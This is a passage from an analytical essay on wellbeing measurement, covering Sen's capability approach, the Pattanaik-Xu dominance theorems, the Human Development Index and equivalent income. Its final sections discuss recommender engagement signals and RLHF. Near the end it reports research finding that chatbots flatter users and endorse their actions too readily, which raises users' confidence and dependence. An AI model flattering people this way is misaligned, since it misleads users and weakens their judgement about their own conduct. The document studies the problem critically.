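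Sugden would value opportunity whatever people may want. On this view, a person benefits from having more options because she can satisfy more of the wants she might turn out to have. *Preferences versus opportunities* notes that economists who take this approach don't need people's choices to reveal consistent or stable preferences. They therefore don't need to work out what someone would want if she were better informed.

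This approach handles adaptive preferences better than one might expect. If a school opens near a woman who has no wish to learn to read, she gains an opportunity, and nobody has to tell her that her indifference is mistaken. She may change her mind next year, which gives Arneson a reason why an option might matter to someone who doesn't want it. However, the view has the same trouble with trivial options as Carter's defence of freedom as valuable regardless of its content.

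It is harder to say how much opportunity someone has. Schokkaert, in *The capabilities approach*, describes a theorem that Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu published in 1990. They compared sets of options by the freedom each offers, and assumed three things:

1. Any two sets with only one option in them offer equal freedom.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

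Together these assumptions imply that a set with more options always offers more freedom. Someone who can only walk to work is as free as someone who can only cycle, and they remain equally free if both gain a bus service. Replacing one option with another never makes a difference, so only the number of options matters.

It follows that a choice of ten washing powders offers more freedom than a choice of nine candidates for president. Sen replied that the result ignores how good the options are, and Schokkaert concludes that people's preferences have to come into the comparison somehow. Sugden might not mind, since he has argued that opportunity can't be measured. He could leave people to buy what they want once they have a fair share of resources. But children can't buy their own schooling, and a town that can afford a school or a bus service, but not both, has to compare them.

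### Qizilbash's reply

The economist Mozaffar Qizilbash partly defends Sen in *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach* (2011). He argues that the objection succeeds against a narrow reading of Sen's approach but has less force against a broad one. He adds that Sen himself criticises the approach, read narrowly, for leaving too little room for liberty.

Sen says that a theory of justice can't consider only capability. With equal care, women tend to live longer than men. A government that cared only about giving everyone an equal chance of a long life might therefore give men more medical attention than women with the same illnesses. Sen thinks this would be unfair to women even if it equalised life expectancy. He gives liberty and fair treatment weight apart from capability, so he could oppose closing the arcade even if he agreed with the town about video games.

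This is a good reply to the fear that a majority will use "reason to value" to ban things, but it doesn't answer all of Sugden's complaint. Although the man remains free to pursue the one activity he enjoys, the town can still give it no weight when it decides what to subsidise or measures how well its residents live.

Qizilbash thinks that Nussbaum's approach is less exposed to Sugden's main criticism, because she follows Mill in letting people act on any desire as long as they don't harm others. Her support for laws against drug use fits badly with that principle. Still, Nussbaum, who has a fixed list, may surprisingly leave people more room to live as they like than Sen, who refuses to write one.

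### Does public reasoning assume a view of the good life?

Jansson argues that Sen relies on perfectionist assumptions of his own. Before any discussion begins, Sen has decided that discussion is valuable, along with the capabilities people need to take part in it. He also seems to value personal autonomy, in the sense that people should examine their values and make them their own.

Jansson considers whether Sen could avoid the charge by defining autonomy without specifying what people should choose. On one such definition, a smoker is autonomous if, on reflection, he wants to want to smoke. But a prisoner who had come to admire his torturers could also meet that condition. Because Sen worries about adaptive preferences, Jansson thinks he needs a richer account that also considers the conditions in which people formed their values. That account would take a position on which lives are good.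 Many people take their values from scripture, a tribal leader or a grandmother, and don't think they would live better by questioning them. Jansson shares Sen's attachment to autonomy, and suggests that Sen could admit to being a perfectionist.

The argument about discussion seems hasty. A town has to settle its priorities somehow. It can hold an open debate because that is a fair way to treat people who disagree, without claiming that people who debate live better than people who stay at home. Even a woman who follows her grandmother in everything can still come to the meeting and say so.

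Jansson's argument about wellbeing is stronger. If a way of life counts towards the woman's wellbeing only after she has examined it, Sen has assumed that an unexamined life is worse for her. Sen could instead require only that her values would survive examination if she tried it. She might then live well by following her grandmother's advice without examining it, but somebody would have to guess what she would conclude after a discussion that never took place. Doctors face the same difficulty when they try to follow an ideal adviser's preferences.

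### Would Sen's view become another theory?

Other critics think Sen leaves too much unspecified. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) that equality of capability is either equality of welfare or equality of resources. If the important capabilities include being happy and respecting oneself, a government that equalised them would be equalising something like welfare. If the government only made up for differences in wealth, health and physical ability, it would be equalising resources, because Dworkin counted a person's physical and mental powers among her resources.

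Sen's basic answer is the one he gave to Rawls, that people differ in what they can do with the same resources. A defender of Dworkin can agree that a disabled woman should have more money than her neighbour, but will find it hard to say how much more without asking what the money would enable her to do. Even if both theories led to the same payment, Sen's would better explain why she should get it.

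Vallentyne offers a friendlier criticism. He argues that the capability view, in its most plausible form, slightly generalises the view that justice concerns people's opportunities for wellbeing. On his account, all functionings matter. Nobody needs to sing beautifully to have a good life, but singing can improve a life a great deal, so a theory about people's chances of living well can't ignore it. He accepts that governments have to concentrate on a few important capabilities, but thinks the basic principles of justice shouldn't exclude any.

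Vallentyne then asks which opportunities count, and includes those that depend on other people. A woman in a temporary coma can't feed herself, but it matters a great deal whether someone will feed her. He leaves out differences that result from people's own choices. If Diligent and Indolent start with the same capabilities and only Diligent works to develop hers, Indolent has no claim to compensation later. Vallentyne admits that this exclusion is controversial, and Sen's approach doesn't obviously require it.

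The remaining question is how to value the opportunities, and Vallentyne points out that both views can use the same theory of value. If we judge capabilities by how much they contribute to people's wellbeing, then having capabilities is the same as having opportunities for wellbeing. If we also count people's agency goals, or value freedom for its own sake, we need a somewhat broader view, which he calls the value of opportunity view.

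Sen can accept most of this without becoming a preference theorist, because Vallentyne leaves open whether wellbeing is subjective or objective. Vallentyne's conclusion that the main task is to find the right theory of value is more awkward for Sen, who mostly offers a procedure for people to settle questions of value together. A good procedure may help them find the right answer, but it doesn't explain what makes that answer right.

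### Lists made with the people concerned

Researchers who want to measure capabilities need a list to start from. In 2003, Robeyns proposed criteria for drawing one up. She argued that researchers should state their list openly and defend it, explain the method behind it, begin with an ideal list before cutting it down to what the data allow, and check that they haven't left out anything important.

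These criteria make a researcher's choices easier to criticise, but the researcher still makes those choices. *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, describes Robeyns and Nussbaum as doing much the same thing, proposing a list to highly educated audiences, listening to the response and revising the list. According to the notes, Robeyns probably doesn't think a vote could settle what belongs on the list.

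The development economist Sabina Alkire gave participants a larger role. In *Valuing Freedoms* (2002), she studied three small projects in Pakistan that the charity Oxfam had supported, in which people raised goats, grew roses or learned to read. She asked the participants how the projects had changed their lives and which changes mattered most to them. To make sure they considered more than income, she prompted them with broad headings adapted from the philosopher John Finnis. These headings are a kind of list, but the participants said what belonged under each one and how much it mattered.

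David Clark interviewed poor South Africans about what a good life involves. Coca-Cola, which no philosopher had put on a list, mattered to them. A critic could blame advertising, and might be right, but a cold drink may also be one of the few pleasures that a poor family can afford and offer to a guest. Nussbaum could say that Coca-Cola is only a means to play or affiliation, both of which are on her list. That is plausible, but if her headings are broad enough to cover anything people mention, no interview could show that she had missed something.

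Interviews can reveal things philosophers overlook, but they are less reliable about things the interviewees have never had. Someone who has never seen a woman hold public office may not think to mention political power. Interviewers can use Alkire's headings to raise subjects that people might not mention themselves, but this lets an outsider choose the subjects.

### The person who loses the vote

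Suppose the villagers themselves decide between a school and subsidised pilgrimages. One woman cares deeply about pilgrimage and not at all about reading. After a long and free discussion, her neighbours vote for the school.

If they gave her a fair hearing, she has no obvious complaint about how they spend the money, since somebody has to lose when people disagree about a shared budget. She would have a stronger complaint if she belonged to a religious minority that lost every vote. Sen's standard helps her a little, although it doesn't force the winners to listen. He asks whether a claim survives open scrutiny, including from outside the village, and a majority's claim can fail that test. He also warns against treating a society's dominant groups as its only voice. For example, he describes Iranian dissidents as Iranian dissidents rather than ambassadors of Western values.

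If her neighbours voted to forbid pilgrimages, Sen would have a different answer, because he thinks some matters are for each person alone to decide. In 1970 he proved that this commitment can conflict with satisfying people's preferences. As Pettit summarises the theorem, no rule for turning individual preferences into a consistent social ranking can do all of the following: work for any set of preferences people might have, rank one outcome above another whenever everyone prefers it, and let at least two people each decide something in their own personal sphere.

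Sen imagined a prude, a libertine and one copy of a scandalous novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each chooses whether to read it himself, the libertine reads it and the prude doesn't, although both would have preferred the prude to read it. So a society that protects personal choices must sometimes accept an outcome that everyone likes less than another. If Sen puts pilgrimage in the woman's personal sphere, her neighbours' preferences don't settle whether she may go, no matter how many of them disagree.

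The village might also decide that literacy counts towards how well its residents live and that pilgrimage doesn't. Once the woman has learned to read, officials will record that her life has improved, even if she can no longer afford the pilgrimage. Her neighbours are entitled to decide how to spend the village's money, but winning a vote doesn't make them right about what is good for her. Sen can say that the discussion may give her reasons she hadn't considered, and that she may persuade the others next year. But if she has heard all their arguments and still disagrees, he has to decide whose judgement counts in assessing her life. If it is hers, his account of wellbeing is close to one based on informed values. If it is theirs, she can object to their list just as she could to Nussbaum's.

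## Can one measure respect both a list and people's own priorities?

Perhaps the woman who lost the vote doesn't need to agree with her neighbours. An official could list health, learning and a few other widely valued goods, then weight them by each resident's own priorities. The woman's illiteracy would be recorded whether she minded it or not, but it would lower her score only slightly if she gave learning little weight.

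A measure that respects both a list and people's own priorities would take something from each side of the dilemma, but it conflicts with dominance, the principle that whoever has more of every listed good is at least as well off. Sen proposed dominance as a starting point for comparing how people live, and few people would question it.

### Sen's notation

Sen set out a formal version of the capability approach in 1985, which Schokkaert explains. A person i has a bundle of goods, xᵢ. The function c turns the goods into characteristics that are the same for everyone, as a bowl of rice contains the same calories whoever eats it. What she gets out of them depends on her body and circumstances, so the function fᵢ that turns characteristics into functionings is her own. Her functionings are then

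bᵢ = fᵢ(c(xᵢ))

and their value is vᵢ(bᵢ). Varying the goods open to her and the ways she could use them gives her capability set, Qᵢ.

In this notation, the dilemma concerns the subscript i on v, which lets the value of each person's functionings depend on her own priorities. Without the subscript, the same functionings have the same value for everyone, whatever people think of them. Sen didn't mean v to measure a person's happiness or desires, and he allowed it to leave some bundles of functionings unranked.

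An official who only wants to describe people's lives does not need v. She can publish everyone's health and schooling side by side, and adding them up would only lose information. But she needs some way of combining them to know who is worst off or how unequal people's lives are.

### Ana and Ben

Pattanaik and Xu (2007), in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, proved that dominance conflicts with even a little respect for people's different priorities. Their theorem is about rankings of people together with their functionings. With such a ranking, an official can say that Ana with one bundle is better off than Ben with another. No ranking can be transitive and also meet three conditions:

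1. **Weak dominance.** If one person has more of every functioning than another, she is at least as well off.
2. **Minimal relativism.** There are two people and two bundles, a and b, such that one person is better off with a than with b, while the other is better off with b than with a.
3. **Continuity.** If someone is better off in one situation than in another, a small enough change in functionings doesn't alter that.

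Transitivity means that if Ana is at least as well off as Ben, and Ben is at least as well off as Carla, then Ana is at least as well off as Carla. Minimal relativism has to require being strictly better off, because if ties were enough, a ranking that treated everybody as equally well off in every situation would meet all the conditions.

An official who accepts people's own views about which bundles are better for them is committed to minimal relativism if at least two people disagree. Suppose Ana thinks health matters three times as much as learning, and Ben thinks the reverse. The table gives the value of four bundles according to each person's priorities.

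| Bundle | Health | Learning | Value by Ana's priorities | Value by Ben's priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 2 | 20 | 12 |
| b | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| c | 6.1 | 2.1 | 20.4 | 12.4 |
| d | 2.1 | 6.1 | 12.4 | 20.4 |

The official now makes four comparisons:

1. Ana is better off with a than with d, because her priorities give a 20 and d only 12.4.
2. Ana with d is at least as well off as Ben with b, because d contains more health and more learning.
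3. Ben is better off with b than with c, because his priorities give b 20 and c only 12.4.
4. Ben with c is at least as well off as Ana with a, because c contains more of both.

Together these claims imply that Ana with a is better off than Ana with a, which is impossible. The official used the numbers only to find out which bundle each person preferred and never compared Ana's numbers with Ben's, so the contradiction remains even if the two scales measure different things.

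The theorem starts with just a and b. Continuity is needed to show that Ana would still be better off with a if b improved slightly, and that Ben would still be better off with b if a improved slightly. An official could reject continuity by adding up health and learning and consulting people's own priorities only to break ties. Since a and b both total 8, Ana would then be better off with a and Ben with b. But d totals 8.2, so the official would have to say that Ana is better off with d than with a, though Ana thinks d is much worse. A measure hardly respects Ana's priorities if the smallest improvement in the total can outweigh them.

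She could also give up transitivity and accept the cycle, but then she couldn't say which of the four situations is worst, and an index is usually meant to identify the worst off. *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2008) also shows that no ranking without cycles can meet the other conditions if dominance is made slightly stronger, so that the person with more is strictly better off.

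### Why dominance looks safer than it is

The usual argument for dominance is that everyone would agree with it. Ana and Ben both prefer d to b, because both would like more health and more learning. Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2013), in *Inequality, income, and well-being*, warn that this argument only appears to respect people's preferences. Ana and Ben agree that d would be better than b for either of them, but it doesn't follow that Ana with d is better off than Ben with b. Bundle d gives Ana a lot of what she cares about least, while b gives Ben a lot of what he cares about most.

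The argument works if we use the same weights for both people. Ana's weights and Ben's both make d worth more than b. But the official had promised to judge each life by the priorities of the person living it.

In their 2008 paper, Pattanaik and Xu find the same pattern in problems that have nothing to do with wellbeing. The philosopher Caspar Hare described a buyer who judges cars by comfort and style. He gives more weight to comfort when comparing two Mercedes, because he thinks that is what a Mercedes is for, and more to style when comparing two Bentleys. If he also thinks that any car with more of both is better, his preferences can form a circle, with each car ranked above the next and the last above the first. He can avoid this by using one set of weights for every car, but Ana and Ben have less reason to share weights, since they are different people with different lives.

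The 2008 paper also contains a result that doesn't need transitivity. Suppose Ana and Ben both have 4 for health and 4 for learning, but the official counts Ana as better off, perhaps because this bundle suits her priorities better. By continuity, Ana would still be better off if both her scores fell slightly, say to 3.99. But Ben would then have more of everything, so dominance implies that he is at least as well off. An official who accepts dominance and continuity can therefore never count one of two people with the same functionings as better off.

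This is a good reason to doubt dominance if people's priorities matter to their wellbeing. A pianist and a footballer who each lose a finger have the same injury, but the pianist has probably lost more. An official could describe their functionings more finely and record that the pianist can no longer play. But she would then have to add a functioning for anything that anyone cares about, and the list would exclude very little.

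### Would it help to compare opportunities?

Comparing capabilities instead of functionings would not make the official's task easier, because opportunities are at least as hard to compare. Pattanaik and Xu's 1990 theorem, which reduces freedom to the number of options, relies on the assumption that any two people with only one option each are equally free.

Sen rejected that assumption. Schokkaert recounts his example of a woman who wants to take a short walk home. In one case she is allowed only to hop home, and in the other only to walk. Sen thought it strange to say that she is just as free when she has to hop.

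This seems right, but it means that we can't measure her freedom without knowing what she prefers. Schokkaert asks whether to count the preferences she has, the ones she might come to have, or the ones a reasonable person could have. Sen considered valuing a set of options by the best one in it, but this method, like standard consumer theory, ignores the loss of all the others.

The cycle returns if the value of people's opportunities depends partly on their priorities. Let A be the set of all bundles with no more health and no more learning than a, and define B, C and D in the same way. By Ana's priorities, A offers better opportunities than D. But D contains everything in B, so Ana's opportunities with D seem at least as good as Ben's with B. By Ben's priorities, B is better than C. But C contains everything in A, so Ben's opportunities with C seem at least as good as Ana's with A. According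 to Schokkaert, Pattanaik and Xu proved similar theorems for sets of opportunities, and for measures that combine opportunities with what people achieve.

### The same weights for everyone

The official can keep dominance by giving everybody the same weights. Schokkaert notes that the economists Bernt Christian Brun and Bertil Tungodden keep dominance even where it conflicts with people's opinions. An objective list theorist can accept this, because he doesn't think the value of health depends on Ana's view of it.

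An index with fixed weights can rise even when everyone thinks they have lost. Suppose the index weights health and learning equally, while Ana gives health three times the weight of learning and Ben does the reverse. A new policy moves Ana from (6, 2) to (2, 7) and Ben from (2, 6) to (7, 2), where the first number is health. Both their totals on the index rise from 8 to 9, but by their own priorities each falls from 20 to 13. Such an index can therefore contradict the Pareto principle, which holds that a change everybody prefers is an improvement. Rawls's proposal to compare people by an index of primary goods has the same difficulty, which economists call the indexing impasse. *Liberal resourcism* (2013) argues that theories that compare people's resources can't rely on dominance either, if they also use each person's own conception of the good life to compare her situations.

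Researchers sometimes take the weights from their data, which makes the choice look more neutral than it is. Principal components analysis, for example, gives more weight to indicators that vary together. But we can't learn how much health matters from the fact that healthy people also tend to be educated. Another method gives rarer deprivations more weight, so illiteracy would count for very little in a village where hardly anyone can read. Fleurbaey (2008), in *Beyond GDP*, warns against the "technocratic imposition of values under the guise of expertise", and thinks experts should make the basic values behind an indicator clear to the public.

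Nussbaum sets a separate threshold for each item, which avoids the need for weights. Decancq and colleagues connect her view with a method of measuring poverty that counts someone as poor if she falls below the threshold on any item. This suits a theory of entitlements, but it sorts people into only two groups, so a person just below one threshold is grouped with a person who lacks everything. It also overrides people's own priorities. If the threshold is 3 for both health and learning, Ana counts as poor with 6 in health and 2 in learning but not with 3 in each, although she would much rather have the first combination.

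### The Human Development Index

The best-known index with common weights is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme publishes for countries. It originally averaged three scores, for life expectancy, education and income. Schokkaert points out that a simple average lets a gain in one score fully offset a loss in another. Yet the programme wrote in 2005 that losses in life expectancy "cannot be compensated for by gains in other areas".

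Since 2010, the programme has multiplied the three scores and taken the cube root. The three still have equal weight, but a country now gains less from a high score in one area if it does badly in another. High scores can still make up for low ones, but less than before. The life expectancy score is zero at 20 years. The income score is zero at $100 per head and rises with the logarithm of income per head. In a country with a life expectancy of 60 and an income of $1,000 per head, about $61 more per head makes up for losing a year of life expectancy. In a country with a life expectancy of 80 and an income of $50,000 per head, it takes about $5,550.

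These figures come from the formula, not from what people in either country think a year of life is worth. Equal weights are easy to explain and to criticise, which is an advantage in a public statistic. But they are no more neutral than other weights, because what "equal" means depends on the scales. If the programme started the life expectancy score from 40 instead of 20, an extra year would matter more.

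The index can't use individual priorities because it works with national averages. In one country, half the people might be healthy and educated and the other half neither. In another, half might be healthy but uneducated, and the rest educated but ill. Both countries could have the same averages. Pattanaik and Xu (2024), in *Multidimensional Well-Being, Deprivation and Inequality*, discuss the difficulties of averaging each good across the population first. They think it more natural to assess each person's wellbeing and then combine the results, but researchers often lack data that show which people have which goods.

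### Leaving some comparisons open

Sen uses the term "intersection approach" for ranking options only where all reasonable weights agree. With Ana's weights and Ben's, the official can say that (7, 4) is better than (3, 5), even though it contains less learning. Ana's weights give the two options scores of 25 and 14, and Ben's give them 19 and 18. So the approach can rank some pairs that dominance cannot, including this one.

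But the theorem doesn't assume that the ranking is complete. The official's four comparisons are already inconsistent, so she has to withdraw at least one. The intersection approach withdraws her judgements about Ana's and Ben's own alternatives. It doesn't rank (6, 2) against (2, 6) for Ana, because Ben's weights differ from hers. Ana could reasonably object that Ben's weights have no bearing on how well off she is. The official doesn't overrule Ana's priorities, but she doesn't follow them either. Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, conclude that the intersection approach doesn't solve the indexing impasse.

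The official could instead accept what Ana and Ben each say about their own alternatives, and refuse to compare Ana with Ben. This would overrule nobody's priorities, but it would not help an aid agency that has to choose which of them to help.

In their 2024 book, Pattanaik and Xu explore a compromise that weakens dominance so that it applies only between people who are very well off and people who are very badly off. Suppose, for example, that the official compares two people only when one scores above 8 on both health and learning and the other scores below 3 on both. The cycle could then arise only if Ana were better off with low scores on both than with high scores on both, and no set of priorities that values health and learning could lead to that.

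This seems the best version of Sen's view. It lets the official say that a starving and unschooled child is worse off than a healthy professor, whatever either of them cares about. But it doesn't help the official compare most of the people in between, and public budgets often concern them.

### Equivalent income

The remaining option is to give up dominance and use each person's own priorities. Asking people how satisfied they are with their lives lets them do the weighting themselves, but their answers don't reliably reflect their priorities. Decancq and colleagues cite research on people who have lost a limb, who may return to a good level of satisfaction but still strongly prefer not to be disabled. Similarly, people in countries with more HIV don't systematically report lower satisfaction, although they would prefer not to have it.

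Fleurbaey favours equivalent income, which uses people's preferences but not their levels of satisfaction. The official first chooses a reference level for everything on the list except income, such as full health. A person's equivalent income is the income that, combined with full health, she would find as good as her actual situation. If she is ill and would give up at most a third of her income for full health, her equivalent income is two thirds of her actual income.

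Here is a simple case. Let m be a person's income, and let her health gap run from 0, for full health, to 1. Suppose she considers two situations equally good whenever ln m − β × gap is the same in both, where β measures how much she cares about health. In full health the gap is 0, so her equivalent income m* satisfies ln m* = ln m − β × gap. Therefore

m* = m × exp(−β × gap)

Ben has an income of 20,000, a health gap of 0.2 and a β of 1, so his equivalent income is about 16,375. Ana is richer and healthier, with an income of 21,000 and a health gap of 0.15. But she cares more about health, with a β of 3, so her equivalent income is about 13,390 and she is worse off than Ben by this measure.

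The result is odder still because Ana and Ben would both choose Ana's situation over Ben's. Ana's equivalent income would be about 10,976 in Ben's situation, and Ben's would be about 18,075 in Ana's. Yet an official who wanted to reduce inequality in equivalent income would have a reason to take money from Ben, who has less money and worse health, and give it to Ana.

The argument for this is that Ana considers her current situation as good as full health with an income of 13,390, and Ben considers his as good as full health with 16,375. If both were fully healthy with those incomes, they would differ only in income, and Ben would be better off because he would have more. Anyone who says that Ana is better off has to reject one of these steps. The last step applies dominance, which is plausible when two people are equally healthy and one has more money.

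Ben could complain that he loses out because of Ana's expensive tastes. Dworkin raised this objection against equalising welfare, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave the example of someone who needs vintage claret and plovers' eggs to be content. A list offers some protection, because the official can leave claret off it. A strong concern for one's health is much harder to dismiss as a luxury. Still, Ana's illness is milder than Ben's, and many people would think that Ben has the stronger claim to help. They can consistently say so if they think that what people owe each other doesn't depend only on wellbeing, or that illness is bad for people regardless of how much they mind it.

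### Who picks the reference level?

The ranking depends on the official's choice of full health as the reference. Suppose she chooses a health gap of 0.2 instead, and asks what income, combined with that level of health, would be just as good for a person as his actual situation. Ben's health is already at that level, so his equivalent income is 20,000. Ana's is about 24,400, because she would need a lot of extra money to accept slightly worse health, so she now ranks as better off. In this example, the ranking changes at a reference gap of about 0.1.

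Decancq and colleagues report that in the 1980s critics attacked equivalent income, then called money-metric utility, for this kind of arbitrariness. The critics also argued that it could favour unequal distributions, and most applied economists gave it up. It came back through the theory of fair allocation, which deals with how to divide resources fairly among people with different tastes.

There is a fairly good reason to choose full health as the reference. If the reference gap were 0.2, two perfectly healthy people with incomes of 20,000 would have different equivalent incomes: about 36,400 for someone with Ana's priorities and about 24,400 for someone with Ben's. The person with Ben's priorities could then claim compensation from the other because he cared less about the good health they both enjoyed. With full health as the reference, healthy people with the same income count as equally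 well off, so differences in how much they value health give none of them a claim on the others.

It is harder to find a reference level for goods like learning and friendship, which don't have a natural upper limit as health more or less does. Suppose a woman without a university education would give up a lot of income for one. She will count as badly off if the official chooses a university education as the reference level, but may count as well off if the official chooses basic literacy. So people's own priorities can't settle everything, and the official has to defend her choice of reference.

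In *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, Fleurbaey (2007) still sees the fairness approach as a third possibility between welfarism, which judges people's situations by their subjective welfare, and perfectionism. He also argues that it can preserve part of dominance. In the example, dominance still holds between people in full health, since the one with more money has the higher equivalent income whatever their priorities. Fleurbaey seems right that the fairness approach differs from both options in the original choice. The official decides which goods to consider and where to make comparisons, but she doesn't tell Ana how much her health should matter to her.

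### How far do people's priorities differ?

The theorem requires only two people who disagree about one pair of bundles, and nearly every town has two such people. How often the conflict matters in practice depends on how much people disagree. Suppose Ben's β is still 1. Ana, who has more money and better health than Ben, counts as worse off than him only if her β is above about 1.66. If her β were 1.1, her equivalent income would be about 17,800, and the measure would agree with dominance.

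People probably differ less about what belongs on a list than about how much each item matters. Decancq and colleagues describe a survey by Alkire, who found that lists with very different philosophical origins were strikingly similar. Official proposals for measuring wellbeing also tend to include material consumption, housing, health, work, leisure, social relations and the natural environment. People agree less about more specific items.

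People who agree on a list's headings may still weight them differently. The Indian survey that asked people to compare years of illness with years in perfect health gives some evidence of how they trade length of life against quality. Answers differed between religious groups and between states, which suggests that priorities vary, although some respondents may just have found it hard to imagine the illnesses. Income and education made no difference to the answers, so a government couldn't infer people's weights from either. It would have to ask them, and most people have never considered what fraction of their income they would give up for better health.

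### Priorities that people have learned

Decancq and colleagues use "preferences" to mean people's well-informed and well-considered ideas about a good life. An official who uses equivalent income therefore has to estimate what each person's β would be after some reflection, much as a doctor might have to guess what a patient would want if he knew more.

Equivalent income handles one kind of adaptation better than satisfaction ratings do. A cheerful woman with an income of 2,000 and poor health doesn't count as well off merely because she is cheerful. If she would still give up a large part of her income to be healthy, the measure records her illness as a serious loss.

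But people can also learn to care less. Suppose the woman's health gap is 0.5. If her β is 2, her equivalent income is about 736. If years without a doctor teach her to expect nothing better and her β falls to 0.2, her equivalent income rises to about 1,810. She appears much better off, although her income and health haven't changed.

The official might set a minimum value for β. That would help the woman, but it would also affect a deaf man who knows what hearing would offer him and wouldn't pay anything for it. With a β of 0 for hearing, the formula counts his deafness as no loss, which matches what he says himself. With a minimum β, the official would record it as a misfortune. Because β measures only how much each of them cares, the official can't tell from it how they came to care so little.

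## What happens when AI systems serve people's expressed preferences?

An official who wants to weight a list by each person's priorities has to ask people what they are. The companies that run social media feeds and chatbots constantly get signs of what people want, and use them to decide what to show or write next. If those signs reveal what is good for each person, these companies may already have the personal measure of wellbeing the official needs.

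### What the signals record

A recommender is a program that picks posts, videos or products for each user, usually by predicting what the user will do. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a post and lingering on it for two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Anyone who treats engagement as the user's good relies on Samuelson's idea that people's choices reveal their preferences, and on the further claim that people are better off with what they choose.

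Other signals fit different theories of wellbeing. A rating at the end of a conversation may record how pleasant it was, which is what a hedonist cares about, or how satisfied the user feels in hindsight. A survey that asks whether she wants more posts like this one records her present desires.

Chatbots also learn from comparisons through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people pick the best of several answers to the same request. Developers train a second program to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to produce answers that this program scores highly. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the people comparing answers are usually judging whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not saying what they want for themselves. Someone can judge an answer good by these standards without thinking that it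 makes the user's life better, so these comparisons don't correspond to any theory of wellbeing.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several things an AI system might follow, including a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if informed, and her objective interests. He warns that many sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour. Researchers usually narrow them down by assuming that people mostly choose what is better for them and make only random mistakes. Tan and colleagues object that people's mistakes are often systematic, and that a program can't infer what people want from their behaviour without information about which mistakes they make.

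### Two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a model of online platforms around a systematic mistake that is familiar from parties. A guest eats nearly all the potato chips in front of him, and the host concludes that he loves chips and refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping that someone would take it away.

In the model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and sees one item after another. Each item costs her W, the value of what she could have been doing instead. While she is still interested, an item is worth v to her on average, and after each item there is a probability q that she stays interested. Once she has lost interest, further items are worth nothing to her. But each item also has a probability p of hooking her impulsive self, in which case she goes on to the next one without deciding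 to. If she visits at all, then on average

items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the time while she is interested and the second covers the items she sees afterwards. Suppose W is 1, v is 3 and q is 0.8. The table shows what happens as the content becomes harder to put down.

| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Items seen | Net benefit by her reflective judgement |
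|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |

When p rises above about 0.91, she expects visiting to leave her worse off, so she stops. A company that recorded only the length of her visits would see them get steadily longer until she deleted her account.

The company could also have lengthened her visits by making the content better. If p is 0 and q rises to 0.875, she again sees 8 items on average, but her net benefit is 16 instead of 7. The company can't tell the two cases apart from the length of her visits. Kleinberg and his co-authors assume that the company wants only to benefit its users, so its error comes from misunderstanding what they want. A company that sells advertising has less reason to correct the error.

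The model assumes the reflective self's standard, because it assigns no value to whatever the user sees on impulse. A hedonist would ask whether she enjoyed those nine extra videos. Heathwood, who counts only genuine attraction, would ask whether they attracted her or she just kept scrolling, as Quinn's man keeps turning on radios. So the model shows that more engagement can leave a person worse off by her own considered judgement, but a defender of impulsive pleasures needn't accept that judgement.

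### What a feed showed and what its users wanted

Milli and colleagues tested whether what people engage with matches their considered judgement. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of posts for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based feed would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the posts in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

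Posts in the engagement-based feed expressed more anger than the most recent posts, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. (A standard deviation here measures how much the recent posts varied.) Participants wanted the engagement-based posts slightly more overall, by 0.06, but wanted the political ones less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this feed. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and a misleading one for political posts.

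The researchers then built a third feed from the ten posts each person most wanted to see, out of the twenty or so they had collected. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed, but mostly because it dropped posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. A desire theorist may see nothing wrong with this, but someone who thinks it is good for people to understand their opponents will think the third feed also serves them badly.

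The third feed drew on only twenty posts, so few civil posts from the other side may have been available. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the audit covers the site shortly before it became X. Since then, much of the research on what people want and what serves them has shifted to chatbots.

### Do people prefer flattery?

Researchers use "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. Given posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour, the models sided with the poster in 51% of the cases in which the forum had decided the poster was in the wrong.

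In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those given a flattering chatbot came away about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends than those given one that didn't flatter. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reports that participants rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality.

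This experiment doesn't quite establish that people prefer the answers that serve them worse. Nobody tracked how the quarrels ended, and some participants may well have been in the right. Even when someone owes an apology, making it may benefit the other person but not the one apologizing.

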